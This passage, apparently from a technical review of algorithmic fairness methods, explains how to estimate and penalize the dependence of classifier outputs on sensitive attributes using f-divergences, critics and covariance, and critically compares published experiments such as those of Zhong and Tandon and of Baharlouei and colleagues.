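On the medical data, the Gaussian kernel reversed the order of about 70% of the pairs. Changing one setting, α, from 0.25 to 1 produced nearly unrelated rankings on the Law School data (−0.15). The exact figures are not very stable either, since a second set of results in the paper gives 0.03, −0.46 and 0.12 for the polynomial kernel.

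Logistic regression, ridge and lasso agree almost perfectly, but this isn't evidence that they are right, because all three fit a straight line to the log of the ratio. In example A, where the groups' averages are equal, the best line is flat, so all three would detect no dependence.

Almajed and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to extreme probabilities. When the groups are equal in size, raising a classifier's probability for group 1 from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises the ratio from 999 to 9,999. For one model on the communities data, 112 records had probabilities above 0.999, and the estimated average ratio was 79.78. Capping the probabilities at 0.999, 0.99 and 0.9 reduced the estimate to 46.17, 8.19 and 0.94, respectively. The true average ratio cannot be 0.94, because it equals 1 + pχ², where χ² is measured between the groups, and is therefore at least 1.

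This formula also shows that the researchers were effectively estimating the chi-squared divergence between two groups. Part of the instability comes from the measure itself, because this divergence has no upper limit. A bounded divergence would limit the influence of extreme ratios, although a poor estimator could still rank models wrongly.

They also created 40 artificial datasets of 1,000 points by gradually moving two normal distributions apart, so they knew the true ratio. For the ten datasets with the most overlap, the Kendall correlation with the true ranking was 0.94 for logistic regression and 0.85 for the polynomial kernel. For the ten with the least overlap, the correlations were 0.87 and −0.16. The test favored logistic regression because the log ratio of two normal distributions with equal variances is exactly linear. Capping probabilities at 0.99 raised the agreement between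 the two estimators from −0.02 to 0.91 on the ten datasets with the least overlap, but gave mixed results on the real data.

An auditor who uses density ratios to compare models should therefore apply at least two quite different estimators, and not rank the models if the estimators give different orders.

### Equalized odds with continuous labels

When the true label Y is yes or no, an auditor can check equalized odds by testing, separately for each label, whether the prediction R is independent of the sensitive attribute S. If an insurer predicts the cost of claims, Y is continuous and almost no two customers have the same value, so the auditor has to test whether R is independent of S given a continuous Y.

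Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that without further assumptions, no valid test of conditional independence has power against any alternative. A test is valid at the 5% level if it rejects at most 5% of the time under every distribution in which conditional independence holds. They show that such a test also rejects at most 5% of the time under every distribution in which conditional independence fails.

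The proof works by hiding the sensitive attribute S in the label Y. It takes data in which R depends on S given Y and changes Y's distant decimal places so that they encode S, for example by making the twentieth digit odd for one group and even for the other. The exact label now reveals the group, so S adds no information about R once Y is known, and conditional independence holds. But the data have barely changed, so a test that rejects conditional independence on the original data more than 5% of the time would do the same on the altered data, where it should reject at most 5% of the time.

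The result requires only that the label be continuous, so it applies even when there are only two groups. A permutation test is always valid for ordinary independence, but to test independence conditional on a continuous label, the auditor has to assume something about how scores and groups vary with the label.

Sorting labels into bins makes such an assumption, and it can fail badly. Suppose Y is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of group 1 at each label equals Y, and the model predicts Y perfectly, which satisfies equalized odds. Within each bin, people with higher labels have higher predictions and are more likely to belong to group 1. With 10,000 people and ten bins, a test for correlation within the bins would wrongly reject equalized odds almost every time. With 100 bins the problem nearly disappears, but each bin then has only about 100 people.

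Shah and Peters propose a test with an assumption that is easier to judge. The auditor predicts R and S separately from Y, multiplies the two prediction errors for each person and checks whether the products average zero, using a statistic called the generalised covariance measure. The test is valid in large samples if both predictions are accurate enough, which mainly means that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n.

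The test detects only dependence that produces a nonzero average covariance given the label. If the pattern in example A occurred at every value of the label, the test would miss it. One remedy is to apply the test to the decisions at each of a fixed list of thresholds and use the largest result. The version of the test for several variables allows this.

### When a simple measure is more reliable

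For a yes/no decision and two groups, the difference in approval rates is better to report than a divergence, which adds no information. The signed difference is also unbiased, but its absolute value averages about 0.025 by chance when each group has 500 people and a true approval rate of 50%.

For scores, covariance is more sensitive when the dependence is a difference in the groups' average scores. Suppose 1,000 people fall into two equal groups and the true correlation between score and group is 0.1. A correlation test at the 5% level detects this almost 90% of the time, but a chi-squared test with 20 bins detects it only about 40% of the time, because the other 18 ways the bins can differ add noise. The correlation test has almost no chance of detecting example A, so the auditor should at least plot the two groups' score distributions before relying on this test.

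If the lender only applies thresholds to the scores, the auditor can report the largest parity gap over all thresholds, which requires no bins or bandwidth. With 500 people in each group and scores that are independent of group, this gap averages about 0.055, half the average total variation for 20 bins. At this sample size, a gap above 0.086 is significant at the 5% level.

The case for simple measures is stronger when groups are small. If a group of 40 people is split into 20 bins, each bin holds two people on average, and any divergence computed from the bins will mostly reflect chance. The group's approval rate is still usable if the auditor reports it with its 95% confidence interval, which is about 15 percentage points either way at a rate of 50%.

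## Training a model with an f-divergence penalty

Training with an f-divergence penalty requires estimating the divergence after every change to the model, usually from a small batch of people, and computing how each weight affects it. An audit needs only one estimate, for the finished model. The methods in this section make training possible by writing the divergence as a maximum over functions called critics. They differ in what the critic takes as input, which determines whether the penalty can detect dependence that covariance misses.

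### Why small batches give biased gradients

The training problem is

minimize (1/N) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ D_f(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, ℓ is the prediction loss for one person, and D_f is an f-divergence that measures how much the output depends on the sensitive attribute. A larger λ gives up more accuracy for less dependence.

Large models learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the program draws a batch of people, computes the gradient of the objective on that batch and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the objective. This works for the prediction loss, which is an average over people, because the batch gradient equals the full-data gradient on average. The f-divergence penalty is a nonlinear function of averages, so its batch gradient is biased.

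If two groups have the same true average score and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.3, the squared difference between the groups' average scores in batches with four people from each group averages 2 × 0.3²/4 = 0.045 instead of zero. With 1,024 people from each group, it averages 0.0002. The excess is proportional to the variance of the scores within the groups, so training a model to minimize the squared difference pulls everyone's score toward the average, which reduces accuracy without improving fairness. Drawing more batches doesn't help, because they all have the same bias.

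Small groups cause a further problem. If a minority makes up 5% of the data, about two thirds of batches of eight contain nobody from it and so give no information about the gap. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022) states that stochastic gradient descent could not be applied directly to the chi-squared penalty because there was no unbiased estimate of the gradient.

### Writing a divergence as a maximum

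A convex function is the maximum of its tangent lines, so

f(t) = max over u of [ut − f\*(u)].

Here u is the slope of a line, and the convex conjugate f\*(u) = max over t of [ut − f(t)] sets its height. Putting t = P(r)/Q(r) into the definition of the divergence gives

D_f(P ‖ Q) = Σᵣ max over u of [u P(r) − f\*(u) Q(r)].

The best slope can differ for each output r. The critic T(r) is the function that gives the slope for each output, so

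D_f(P ‖ Q) = max over T of {E_P[T] − E_Q[f\*(T)]}.

For a fixed critic, both terms are averages over people, so the gradient from a batch is correct on average. However, training must now adjust the model's weights to lower the expression in braces while adjusting the critic's weights to raise it.

For chi-squared, f(t) = (t − 1)². The expression ut − (t − 1)² is largest at t = 1 + u/2, which gives f\*(u) = u + u²/4. The best critic is T(r) = 2(P(r)/Q(r) − 1), which is positive for outputs more common under P than under Q and negative for those less common.

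Suppose a bank approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. The best critic T equals 1 for approvals and −2/3 for refusals. The average of T in group 1 is 0.333, and the average of f\*(T) in group 0 is 0.167. The difference, 0.167, matches the divergence calculated directly, 0.2²/0.4 + 0.2²/0.6.

Now suppose the bank moves both approval rates to 50% but the critic stays the same. The expression falls to −0.18, although the true divergence is zero. With this outdated critic, the bank could lower the expression further by approving fewer people in group 1 and more in group 0. Updating the critic too rarely can therefore push the model past parity into the opposite disparity.

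*Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026), which alters training data to make later models fairer, also uses a trained critic, but to limit the f-divergence between the original and altered data rather than to penalize unfairness.

### A neural network as the critic

Zhong and Tandon use a small neural network as the critic and alternate between two kinds of update:

1. With the classifier fixed, they adjust the critic for a set number of steps to raise the expression for each pair of groups.
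2. With the critic fixed, they adjust the classifier once to lower the prediction loss plus λ times the sum of these expressions.

In the second step, the critic's slope determines how the classifier changes. If the critic rises steeply around a score of 0.6, small changes to scores there affect the penalty, so the classifier adjusts them. Where the critic is flat, the penalty has no effect on the scores.

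| Data | Batch size | Critic | Critic steps per classifier update | Range of λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, Law School, synthetic | 2,048 | Two layers of 5 nodes | 100 | 0 to 9 |
| Adult | 2,048 | Two layers of 5 nodes | 10 for parity, 1 for equalized odds | 0 to 9 |
| CelebA | 256 | Three layers of 10 nodes | 3 | 0 to 500 |

The critic can be this small even for photographs because it takes only the classifier's outputs and the sensitive attribute as inputs, not the images. A hundred critic steps therefore take little compute.

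The design of the critic still matters a great deal. On COMPAS, Zhong and Tandon compared three activation functions (the nonlinear function that each node applies), with the weight of the divergence penalty fixed at λ = 9. The parity gap was 0.108 with ReLU, 0.024 with SeLU and 0.018 with the sigmoid, compared with 0.126 for a classifier trained without a penalty. Accuracy was 0.667 with ReLU and about 0.60 with the other two. Someone who had tried only ReLU might have concluded that the penalty has little effect.

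The critic must also be able to produce the values that the best critic takes. For chi-squared, these run from −2 upward. A network that ends in a sigmoid only produces values between 0 and 1, so it can't produce the negative values needed for outputs that are less common under P.

More critic steps aren't always better, because if all 100 steps use the same batch, a flexible critic nearly reaches the maximum for that batch. This maximum is the batch's plug-in divergence, which is biased upward. Using a critic with few nodes and a batch of 2,048 people keeps this bias small. Zhong and Tandon do not prove that their procedure converges.

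### One number per class and group

Baharlouei and colleagues replace the neural network with a table that has one number, Aⱼₖ, for each class j and group k. A lender with two possible decisions and two groups needs just four numbers. Their penalty compares the joint distribution of prediction and group with the product of the marginals, and person i contributes

ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ Σⱼₖ [Aⱼₖ Fⱼ(xᵢ) 1(sᵢ = k) − f\*(Aⱼₖ) πₖ Fⱼ(xᵢ)]

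to the objective. Fⱼ(xᵢ) is the predicted probability of class j, which comes from the softmax, the final step that turns a classifier's raw outputs into probabilities. The program counts each group's share πₖ once, over the whole dataset. Because the objective is the average of these contributions, even a batch of one person gives an unbiased gradient. At each step, the algorithm draws a batch, moves the weights θ to lower the objective and moves the numbers Aⱼₖ to raise it.

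Baharlouei and colleagues prove that, for any batch size, the algorithm finds an ε-stationary point, where the gradient is no larger than ε, in a number of steps proportional to at most 1/ε⁸. They assume that:

- the loss and the predicted probabilities change smoothly with the weights;
- every group appears in the data;
- the average predicted probability of every class stays above some positive limit throughout training.

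Halving ε multiplies this bound by 256. For chi-squared, the bound grows as 1/ε⁵, so halving ε multiplies it by only 32. It grows more slowly because the chi-squared objective has at least a fixed amount of downward curvature in every Aⱼₖ, which makes the best table unique and stable as the model changes.

The theorem only guarantees a stationary point, where small changes to the weights hardly improve the objective, but the model need not be accurate or fair. Its step size is proportional to ε⁴ for θ and ε² for A, so high precision requires a much larger step size for A than for θ. The experiments instead used a smaller one for A, 10⁻⁶ compared with 10⁻⁵ for θ. The proof also bounds only the best values of Aⱼₖ, while the gradients depend on the current values, which the algorithm does not limit.

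Lowy and colleagues had already developed this approach for chi-squared, under the name FERMI. They use a matrix W in place of A, but the two objectives are the same if

Wₖⱼ = √πₖ (1 + Aⱼₖ/2).

FERMI is therefore the chi-squared case of f-FERM. Its algorithm keeps W within a bounded set, a limit that f-FERM lacks, though Lowy and colleagues report good results without this step. They also prove that a version that uses each person's data only once approaches a stationary point of the objective for the whole population, given enough data, though their theorem includes no estimate of how much is needed.

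An unbiased gradient is also useful when many people's sensitive attributes are missing. Lowy and colleagues hid the sex attribute in a random 90% of the Adult training records, and FERMI did only slightly worse than with complete data. This result depends on the values being missing at random, which is doubtful if people choose whether to disclose them.

Baharlouei and colleagues extend f-FERM to cases where the population changes after training by penalizing the largest divergence among distributions close to the training data. For small changes, they approximate this by adding a term for how quickly the divergence grows as the distribution changes. For large ones, they raise each joint probability by δ and lower each product of marginals by δ, keeping both between 0 and 1. This can fail for small groups. If a minority makes up 5% of applicants and the lender approves 20% overall, the product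 for minority approvals is 0.01, so δ = 0.01 reduces it to zero and makes the KL or chi-squared penalty infinite. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) develops a version of the chi-squared method for the same purpose.

### What the averaged penalty measures

Because f-FERM and FERMI average the softmax outputs within each group, their penalties depend only on those averages. With two classes and two groups, let m₁ and m₀ be the groups' average predicted probabilities of approval, and m the overall average. The ratio of joint to product is mₖ/m for approvals in group k and (1 − mₖ)/(1 − m) for refusals. All four ratios equal 1 when m₁ = m₀, so the penalty is then zero for every f. For chi-squared,

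penalty = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)² / [m(1 − m)] = Cov(R, S)² / [p(1 − p) m(1 − m)],

where p is the share of group 1.

The penalty is thus the squared covariance between score and group, divided by a factor that depends only on the group sizes and the average score. Because it uses a bounded surrogate, it is not sensitive to outliers in the way the decision-boundary covariance is. With more classes or groups, the penalty still depends only on averages, though on a larger table of them.

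In example A, where the averages are equal, both the penalty and its gradient are zero, so training would not reduce the gap of one third. A critic that takes individual scores as input does detect the difference. When it compares group A with the pooled scores, the best chi-squared critic equals −2/3, 2 and −2 at scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the divergence is 5/9.

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, had identified this problem in their own mutual-information penalty. "Model-based independence" treats each decision as a random draw with the predicted probability, while "actual independence" concerns the decisions a fixed rule produces. They illustrate the difference with a model that has one yes/no feature. In one group, 50% of people with a positive label and 20% of the rest have the feature, compared with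 40% and 30% in the other group. If 40% of each group have a positive label, the average predicted probability is 0.4 in both groups. But having the feature raises the prediction to 0.63 in the first group and only 0.47 in the second. A threshold of 0.5 therefore approves 32% of the first group and nobody in the second.

They then computed the mutual information from the decisions instead, and report a drastic improvement in fairness. The new penalty has no usable gradient, so they minimized it with Powell's method, which doesn't need one. That method is feasible for a logistic regression but not for a network with millions of weights.

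A steeper sigmoid is a more practical remedy. With two classes, the softmax output is a sigmoid of the difference d between the two raw outputs, so the averaged penalty already uses one of the surrogates that Yao and colleagues studied, σ(wd) with w = 1. Raising w inside the penalty keeps the batch gradients unbiased. As before, a larger w matches the model's decisions more closely but leaves less usable slope.

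The averaged penalty works better when the model's predictions are confident. Replacing a score r with a decision at a threshold of 0.5 changes it by min(r, 1 − r), so

parity gap ≤ |m₁ − m₀| + u₁ + u₀,

where uₖ is the average of min(r, 1 − r) in group k. If every score is within 0.02 of 0 or 1, the last two terms add at most 0.04. In example A they add 0.60.

Equal averages can hide differences on real data too. In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on US census data about employment, penalizing the difference between men's and women's average scores. The averages became almost equal, but the score distributions remained clearly different.

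### Which distribution Zhong and Tandon estimate

Whether Zhong and Tandon's penalty has the same weakness depends on what their critic receives. They define each group's distribution over the decision Ŷ, which has only two values. With two groups, a divergence between such distributions detects no dependence that the difference in approval rates would miss. But they describe the critic as taking the classifier's outputs, which are probabilities. A critic that receives individual probabilities estimates the divergence between score distributions, which is a stronger measure than covariance. The critic probably receives probabilities, because a 0/1 decision would give the classifier no gradient.

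Their appendix adds to the confusion by presenting a sum over the two outcomes 0 and 1 as another estimator of the same divergence. If the program computes the two probabilities by averaging the classifier's outputs, this version has the same weakness as f-FERM. In their tests, the two estimators scored within 0.02 of each other on every dataset. Their best parity result on Law School came from the sum over two outcomes, so it can't be evidence for comparing whole score distributions.

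### Choosing f, λ, the batch size and the critic

The choice of f often matters little. When dependence is weak, every f-divergence with a smooth f is approximately ½f″(1) × χ², so changing f mostly has the same effect as changing λ. This helps explain why Baharlouei and colleagues found no significant difference between divergences when the sensitive attribute had two values. With four groups and batches of eight, the results differed, but no divergence was best in every experiment, so they recommend choosing f by cross-validation.

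The same approximation makes the values of λ comparable across divergences. The table shows the largest λ used for each divergence. At larger values, the model predicted 0 for everyone.

| Divergence | Largest λ | Penalty when dependence is weak | Equivalent λ for chi-squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chi-squared | 300 | χ² | 300 |
| KL | 150 | χ²/2 | 75 |
| Squared Hellinger, without the ½ | 250 | χ²/4 | 63 |
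| Reverse KL | 50 | χ²/2 | 25 |
| Jensen–Shannon, without the ½ | 110 | χ²/4 | 28 |

A value of λ from one paper may not suit a different penalty. A proof in *Dr. FERMI* suggests a rough scale for λ. A model whose outputs ignore the features has a penalty of zero and some loss B. The best model's loss plus penalty can't be higher than B, so its divergence is at most B/λ. With the logistic loss, predicting 0.5 for everyone gives B = 0.69. To keep the difference in average scores below 0.05 for two equal groups, chi-squared must be at most 0.0025, which this argument guarantees at about λ = 277. Training may not find the best model, so the practical approach is to try a range of λ values and plot accuracy against the parity gap. Baharlouei and colleagues trained with λ = 0 for the first 300 passes through the data, so that the model learned to predict before the penalty was applied.

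*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) proposes a different divergence and reports that its trade-off between accuracy and fairness varied less across settings than that of standard penalties. This could reduce the tuning needed, even if its best result is no better than theirs.

The number of people in a batch from the smallest group matters more than the total batch size. A batch of 2,048 contains about 100 people from a 5% minority, while a batch of 64 contains about three. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) describes stratified batches, which include every group in constant proportions. Constant proportions matter when a method enforces parity within each batch, because the groups can still differ overall. Suppose one batch has three people from group A and one from group B, all with scores of 0.8, and another has one from A and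 three from B, all with scores of 0.2. The groups have equal averages within each batch, but over both batches group A averages 0.65 and group B averages 0.35.

The critic should take individual scores if the organization will use the scores themselves or several thresholds. If it will use only one threshold, a table of averages with a steep sigmoid is simpler and targets the decision more directly. In either case, these signs during training point to a problem:

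| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone gets the same decision | λ is too large | Lower λ, or introduce it later |
| The favored group keeps changing, or the estimated divergence is clearly negative | The critic is out of date | More critic steps, or smaller steps for the model |
| The penalty is near zero but the parity gap is large | The critic is too weak, or the penalty uses only averages | A more flexible critic that takes scores, or a steeper sigmoid |
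| The gap is small in training but large for new people | Overfitting | A simpler model or more data |

### The final check

As with a covariance constraint, the final check is the parity gap in decisions about people whose data wasn't used to train the model or choose λ. A low penalty can't replace this check, because the penalty can also be low when the critic is weak.

Han and colleagues propose measuring the area between the two groups' cumulative score distributions when the threshold may change. For scores between 0 and 1, this area is the average parity gap over all thresholds, and it is zero only if the distributions are the same. In example A the area is 0.2, because the gap is one third for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9 and zero elsewhere.

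The average gap over thresholds can still be small when the gap at one threshold is large. If everyone in one group scores 0.49 and everyone in the other scores 0.51, the area is only 0.02, but an organization that uses a threshold of 0.5 refuses everyone in the first group and approves everyone in the second. The practitioner should therefore report both the area and the largest gap over the thresholds that the organization might use.

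## What the experimental comparisons show

Most published comparisons favor f-divergence penalties over covariance penalties, but the advantage is smaller and less certain than it appears from the headline figures. The comparisons mainly measure gaps in yes/no decisions between two groups, where covariance captures all dependence. They therefore test how well a penalty computed from scores serves as a proxy for the decision gap, and how easily training can reduce that penalty.

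### How Zhong and Tandon score a method

Zhong and Tandon ran the most direct test. They trained each method at a range of penalty weights λ, five times each with different random seeds, and plotted test accuracy against the parity gap. They joined the best points with straight lines. This is legitimate because a lender can use one classifier for a random half of its applicants and another for the rest. The lender's accuracy is then the average of the two classifiers' accuracies, and its parity gap is at most the average of their gaps.

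The method's score is the area under the resulting curve. Zhong and Tandon also report a "low-bias" area, which covers only gaps no larger than that of a classifier trained without a penalty, because larger gaps don't require a penalty.

The paper doesn't state how it scales the low-bias area, but its figures are consistent with the area being the method's average accuracy as the allowed gap runs from zero to the unconstrained gap. If accuracy stays at its unconstrained level for all larger gaps, this interpretation reproduces the overall areas for covariance and f-divergence to within 0.01 on all five datasets. It also explains why the overall areas hardly differ. On Adult, the unconstrained gap is 0.087, so every method would have the same accuracy over the remaining 91% of the range.

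The classifier was a small neural network and the sensitive attribute was race (white or other), except on CelebA, where the classifier was a standard image network and the sensitive attribute was gender. The synthetic dataset, Moon, has 15,000 points in two interleaved half circles. About 65% of one group and 35% of the other have a positive label.

| Dataset | Overall: covariance | Overall: f-divergence | Low-bias: covariance | Low-bias: f-divergence | Low-bias: lottery |
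| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moon | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.830 ± 0.011 | 0.884 ± 0.021 | 0.74 |
| COMPAS | 0.67 ± 0.00 | 0.67 ± 0.00 | 0.615 ± 0.027 | 0.650 ± 0.021 | 0.61 |
| Adult | 0.84 ± 0.00 | 0.85 ± 0.01 | 0.778 ± 0.017 | 0.883 ± 0.026 | 0.80 |
| Law School | 0.71 ± 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.662 ± 0.033 | 0.701 ± 0.003 | 0.63 |
| CelebA | 0.74 ± 0.00 | 0.76 ± 0.01 | 0.675 ± 0.019 | 0.712 ± 0.022 | 0.66 |

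The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the area for choosing at random between the unconstrained classifier and one that gives everyone the more common label. This baseline uses no fairness method, so any useful penalty should beat it.

The f-divergence penalty has the larger low-bias area on all five datasets. On COMPAS, Law School and CelebA, its advantage is almost 4 percentage points of average accuracy. That difference would matter in practice, but it is only one to two standard deviations of the results.

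The figures for Adult are hard to believe, although the paper's headline gain of about 13% over the best competitor comes from them. The average accuracy of 0.883 is well above the 0.843 that the same network reached with no penalty, and above the highest accuracy on Adult in the other comparisons described below, 0.856. Covariance, at 0.778, did worse than the lottery. Either the area on Adult has a different scale or something went wrong in computing it.

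On Moon, two other methods scored higher than the f-divergence penalty. One estimates each group's score distribution by kernel density estimation (0.895 ± 0.003), and the other penalizes differences in error rates (0.887 ± 0.017). But the kernel density method was the worst on COMPAS, at 0.575.

For equalized odds, the low-bias areas were:

| Dataset | Covariance | Best competitor | f-divergence |
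| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moon | 0.721 ± 0.042 | 0.801 ± 0.032 (error rates) | 0.809 ± 0.011 |
| COMPAS | 0.636 ± 0.003 | 0.636 ± 0.003 (covariance) | 0.643 ± 0.002 |
| Adult | 0.704 ± 0.068 | 0.820 ± 0.003 (kernel density) | 0.904 ± 0.017 |
| Law School | 0.624 ± 0.013 | 0.676 ± 0.012 (kernel density) | 0.680 ± 0.004 |
| CelebA | 0.640 ± 0.017 | 0.640 ± 0.007 (error rates) | 0.676 ± 0.012 |

The clearest improvement is on CelebA. On Moon, COMPAS and Law School, the margin over the best competitor is less than 0.01. On Adult, accuracy again exceeds that of the unconstrained model, whose equalized-odds gap was only 0.0165. Chance could produce a gap of that size in a test set of 12,661 people, so there was little unfairness to remove.

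### The best of nine variants

The f-divergence column shows the best result from nine variants, which combine three divergences (KL, squared Hellinger and chi-squared) with three ways of estimating them, while covariance had only one variant. Zhong and Tandon report accuracy and fairness on the test data and describe no separate validation data for choosing among the variants.

They do publish the overall area for all nine, which allows a fairer comparison. For demographic parity, the median of the nine equals the area for covariance on all four real datasets (0.67, 0.84, 0.71 and 0.74) and is slightly lower on Moon (0.93 against 0.94). The overall area is a crude measure, as the Adult example shows. Still, someone who picked a divergence and an estimator before seeing the results could have expected to do about as well as with covariance.

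Some of the best variant's lead is due to chance. If all nine variants were equally good and results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the nine five-run averages would be about 0.013 too high, a third of the low-bias advantage on COMPAS, Law School and CelebA.

The penalty weights are another reason to doubt the comparison. Zhong and Tandon list a single range of λ for each dataset, from 0 to 9 on the tabular data, and mention no separate range for each method. But the same λ can have a much stronger effect with one penalty than with another. At λ = 9 on Law School, the AUROC among white applicants was 0.80 with the f-divergence penalty and 0.56 with covariance, where 0.5 is chance. On Adult, the two were almost the same (0.88 and 0.87). Zhong and Tandon interpret such figures as evidence that their method preserves accuracy within each group, but they could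 equally mean that λ = 9 was much too strong for covariance on Law School. Comparing the methods at the same parity gap would settle which explanation is right.

It is also unclear which measure the "correlation" baseline used. Zhong and Tandon describe it as a penalty on a correlation coefficient, but cite the paper by Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui, which they elsewhere credit with maximal correlation. They say they used the original authors' code or code adapted from a public toolkit. If the baseline was maximal correlation, then for two groups its square is the chi-squared divergence, and the comparison is between two estimates of an f-divergence. If it was ordinary correlation, the citation is misleading. The baseline's low-bias area for demographic parity was 0.736 on Adult, below covariance, and 0.699 on CelebA, above it. Neither number is much evidence about plain correlation without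 knowing which measure the code computed.

A test with four groups, defined by race and gender together, is more favorable to covariance:

| Dataset | Low-bias: covariance | Low-bias: chi-squared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 0.619 ± 0.041 | 0.633 ± 0.009 |
| Adult | 0.809 ± 0.076 | 0.807 ± 0.023 |
| Law School | 0.686 ± 0.037 | 0.700 ± 0.017 |

All three differences are smaller than the standard deviation for covariance. This near tie is not surprising, because covariance with one indicator per group captures all dependence in a yes/no decision. A stronger measure could help more if covariance were reduced to a single number, which can hide differences between several groups.

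### What differs besides the measure

The covariance baseline used the signed distance from the decision boundary, which is unbounded, while the f-divergence critic received the classifier's outputs, which lie between 0 and 1. The two penalties therefore differed in their surrogate as well as in their measure of dependence. The difference in surrogate matters because the classifier was a flexible network, and Lohaus and colleagues had already found that the distance-based constraint works poorly with flexible models.

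Zhong and Tandon's own results suggest that the surrogate explains a good part of the difference. Their estimator that sums over the two decisions scored about as well as the neural critic, though it may detect no more than covariance does.

A better baseline would be the difference between the groups' average scores. This difference is also a covariance, up to a constant factor, but it uses the same bounded outputs as the f-divergence penalty.

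### Small batches

In Baharlouei and colleagues' tests of f-FERM on Adult, the choice of divergence mattered only when gender and race were both sensitive attributes and batches were small. In that setting, KL stood out at small λ, where it improved both accuracy and parity, but no divergence was best throughout.

Part of that variation may come from the training procedure. Baharlouei and colleagues used the same two step sizes for every divergence, although the best values of the trained parameters differ between divergences.

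A later experiment compared f-FERM, using reverse KL divergence, with three earlier methods, both with the full dataset at each step and with batches of 64, 8 and 2. f-FERM did well at every batch size, while the other methods became much worse as batches shrank. This is good evidence that unbiased gradients, which f-FERM was designed to provide, are useful, but weaker evidence that f-divergences are, because two of the three competitors also penalize strong measures of dependence. In further tests with batches of 64, f-FERM had a better trade-off on COMPAS for equal true positive rates and on German credit for equalized odds.

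These experiments show no visible comparison with covariance, because Baharlouei and colleagues left Zafar and colleagues' method out of their plot, saying that it did worse than the methods shown. They included a useful reference line for a classifier that randomly replaces its predictions with refusals, which is the same idea as the lottery column above.

Two other experiments tested fairness when the data change after training. In one, the researchers flipped the recorded gender of up to 20% of people in Adult and compared models at 80% accuracy. The versions of f-FERM built for such changes had smaller parity gaps than the competing methods. In the other, they trained models on census data from California or Texas and tested them in all 50 states. The f-FERM version for large changes kept parity best, but the version for small changes was more accurate.

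### Maximal correlation against plain correlation

Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues (2019), in *Rényi Fair Inference*, compared penalties based on maximal correlation, HSIC and Pearson correlation. They trained logistic regressions on Adult, German credit and the bank customer data. When there were two groups, they measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' positive prediction rates, which the four-fifths rule also uses. When combinations of two attributes defined the groups, they used the largest parity gap between any two groups.

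The maximal correlation penalty reduced accuracy the least, especially at high levels of fairness. With the other two penalties, fairness stopped improving beyond some point, however large λ was. Baharlouei and colleagues attribute this to nonlinear dependence that penalties based on linear measures can't remove.

For two groups, that explanation doesn't work if the Pearson penalty used scores. The researchers compute maximal correlation from each group's average predicted probability. With a yes/no label, its square equals f-FERM's chi-squared penalty, which is the squared covariance between score and group divided by p(1 − p) m(1 − m), where p is one group's share and m is the average score. The squared Pearson correlation has the same formula with the variance of the scores in place of m(1 − m), so both penalties are zero exactly when the groups have equal average scores. The difference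 in results must therefore come from the denominators, the training procedure, or a different input to the Pearson penalty, such as the distance from the boundary. The paper does not specify which input it used.

The explanation is more plausible for combinations of attributes. The maximal-correlation penalty treated each combination as a separate group. If the Pearson penalty handled gender and race separately, or gave the four groups a single numerical code, it could be zero while large differences between the combinations remained. Using one indicator per combination would fix this problem without requiring a stronger measure.

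The German credit results are weak evidence because the test set had only 200 people. Even with two groups of equal size, the standard error of the parity gap could be as large as 0.07.

In a separate run with a small neural network on Adult, the maximal-correlation penalty raised the ratio of positive rates for the two genders from 31% to 80%, which just meets the four-fifths rule. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 83.3%, and training took 915 seconds instead of 731.

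### The Cauchy–Schwarz regularizer

A more recent proposal, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), compares the two groups' score distributions P and Q with

D_CS(P, Q) = −ln [ (Σᵣ P(r)Q(r))² / (Σᵣ P(r)² × Σᵣ Q(r)²) ],

with integrals in place of sums for continuous scores. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the fraction is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the distributions are the same. The divergence is therefore zero only under independence. In example A, where the groups have equal averages, it is −ln(4/25), or 1.83. In training, the researchers estimate it from the similarity of every pair of scores in a batch, using a Gaussian kernel.

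Unlike an f-divergence, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence can be small even when the parity gap is large. Suppose half of each group scores exactly 0.5. The rest of group A is spread evenly over 100 scores above 0.5, and the rest of group B over 100 scores below it. The divergence is only 0.02, because squaring the probabilities gives almost no weight to scores that few people have. Yet a threshold just above 0.5 approves half of group A and nobody in group B. The kernel reduces this problem in practice by treating nearby scores as similar, but a small divergence still doesn't guarantee a small parity gap in general.

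The paper's theoretical argument is that the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is "tighter" than KL. It states that for two Gaussians, this divergence is never larger than KL in either direction. But the formula in the proof gives only half of the divergence defined above. The full divergence equals KL when the two Gaussians have the same variance and can be larger when their variances differ. Scores between 0 and 1 are not Gaussian either, and the researchers say they assumed Gaussians only for convenience. Even if the bound held, a smaller penalty wouldn't necessarily be a better one, since halving a penalty has the same effect as halving λ.

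The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. The researchers used ten splits of each dataset and tuned the settings by cross-validation on the training data. One of their baselines penalizes the difference in average scores, which is the bounded form of covariance that Zhong and Tandon left out of their comparison. The table gives accuracy and parity gap on test data. ACS is the American Community Survey, a newer source of census data.

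| Dataset, attribute | No penalty: gap | Average scores: accuracy, gap | Cauchy–Schwarz: accuracy, gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, gender | 0.165 | 0.824, 0.013 | 0.833, 0.024 |
| Adult, race | 0.135 | 0.836, 0.025 | 0.835, 0.022 |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.132 | 0.642, 0.058 | 0.643, 0.013 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.172 | 0.650, 0.087 | 0.656, 0.018 |
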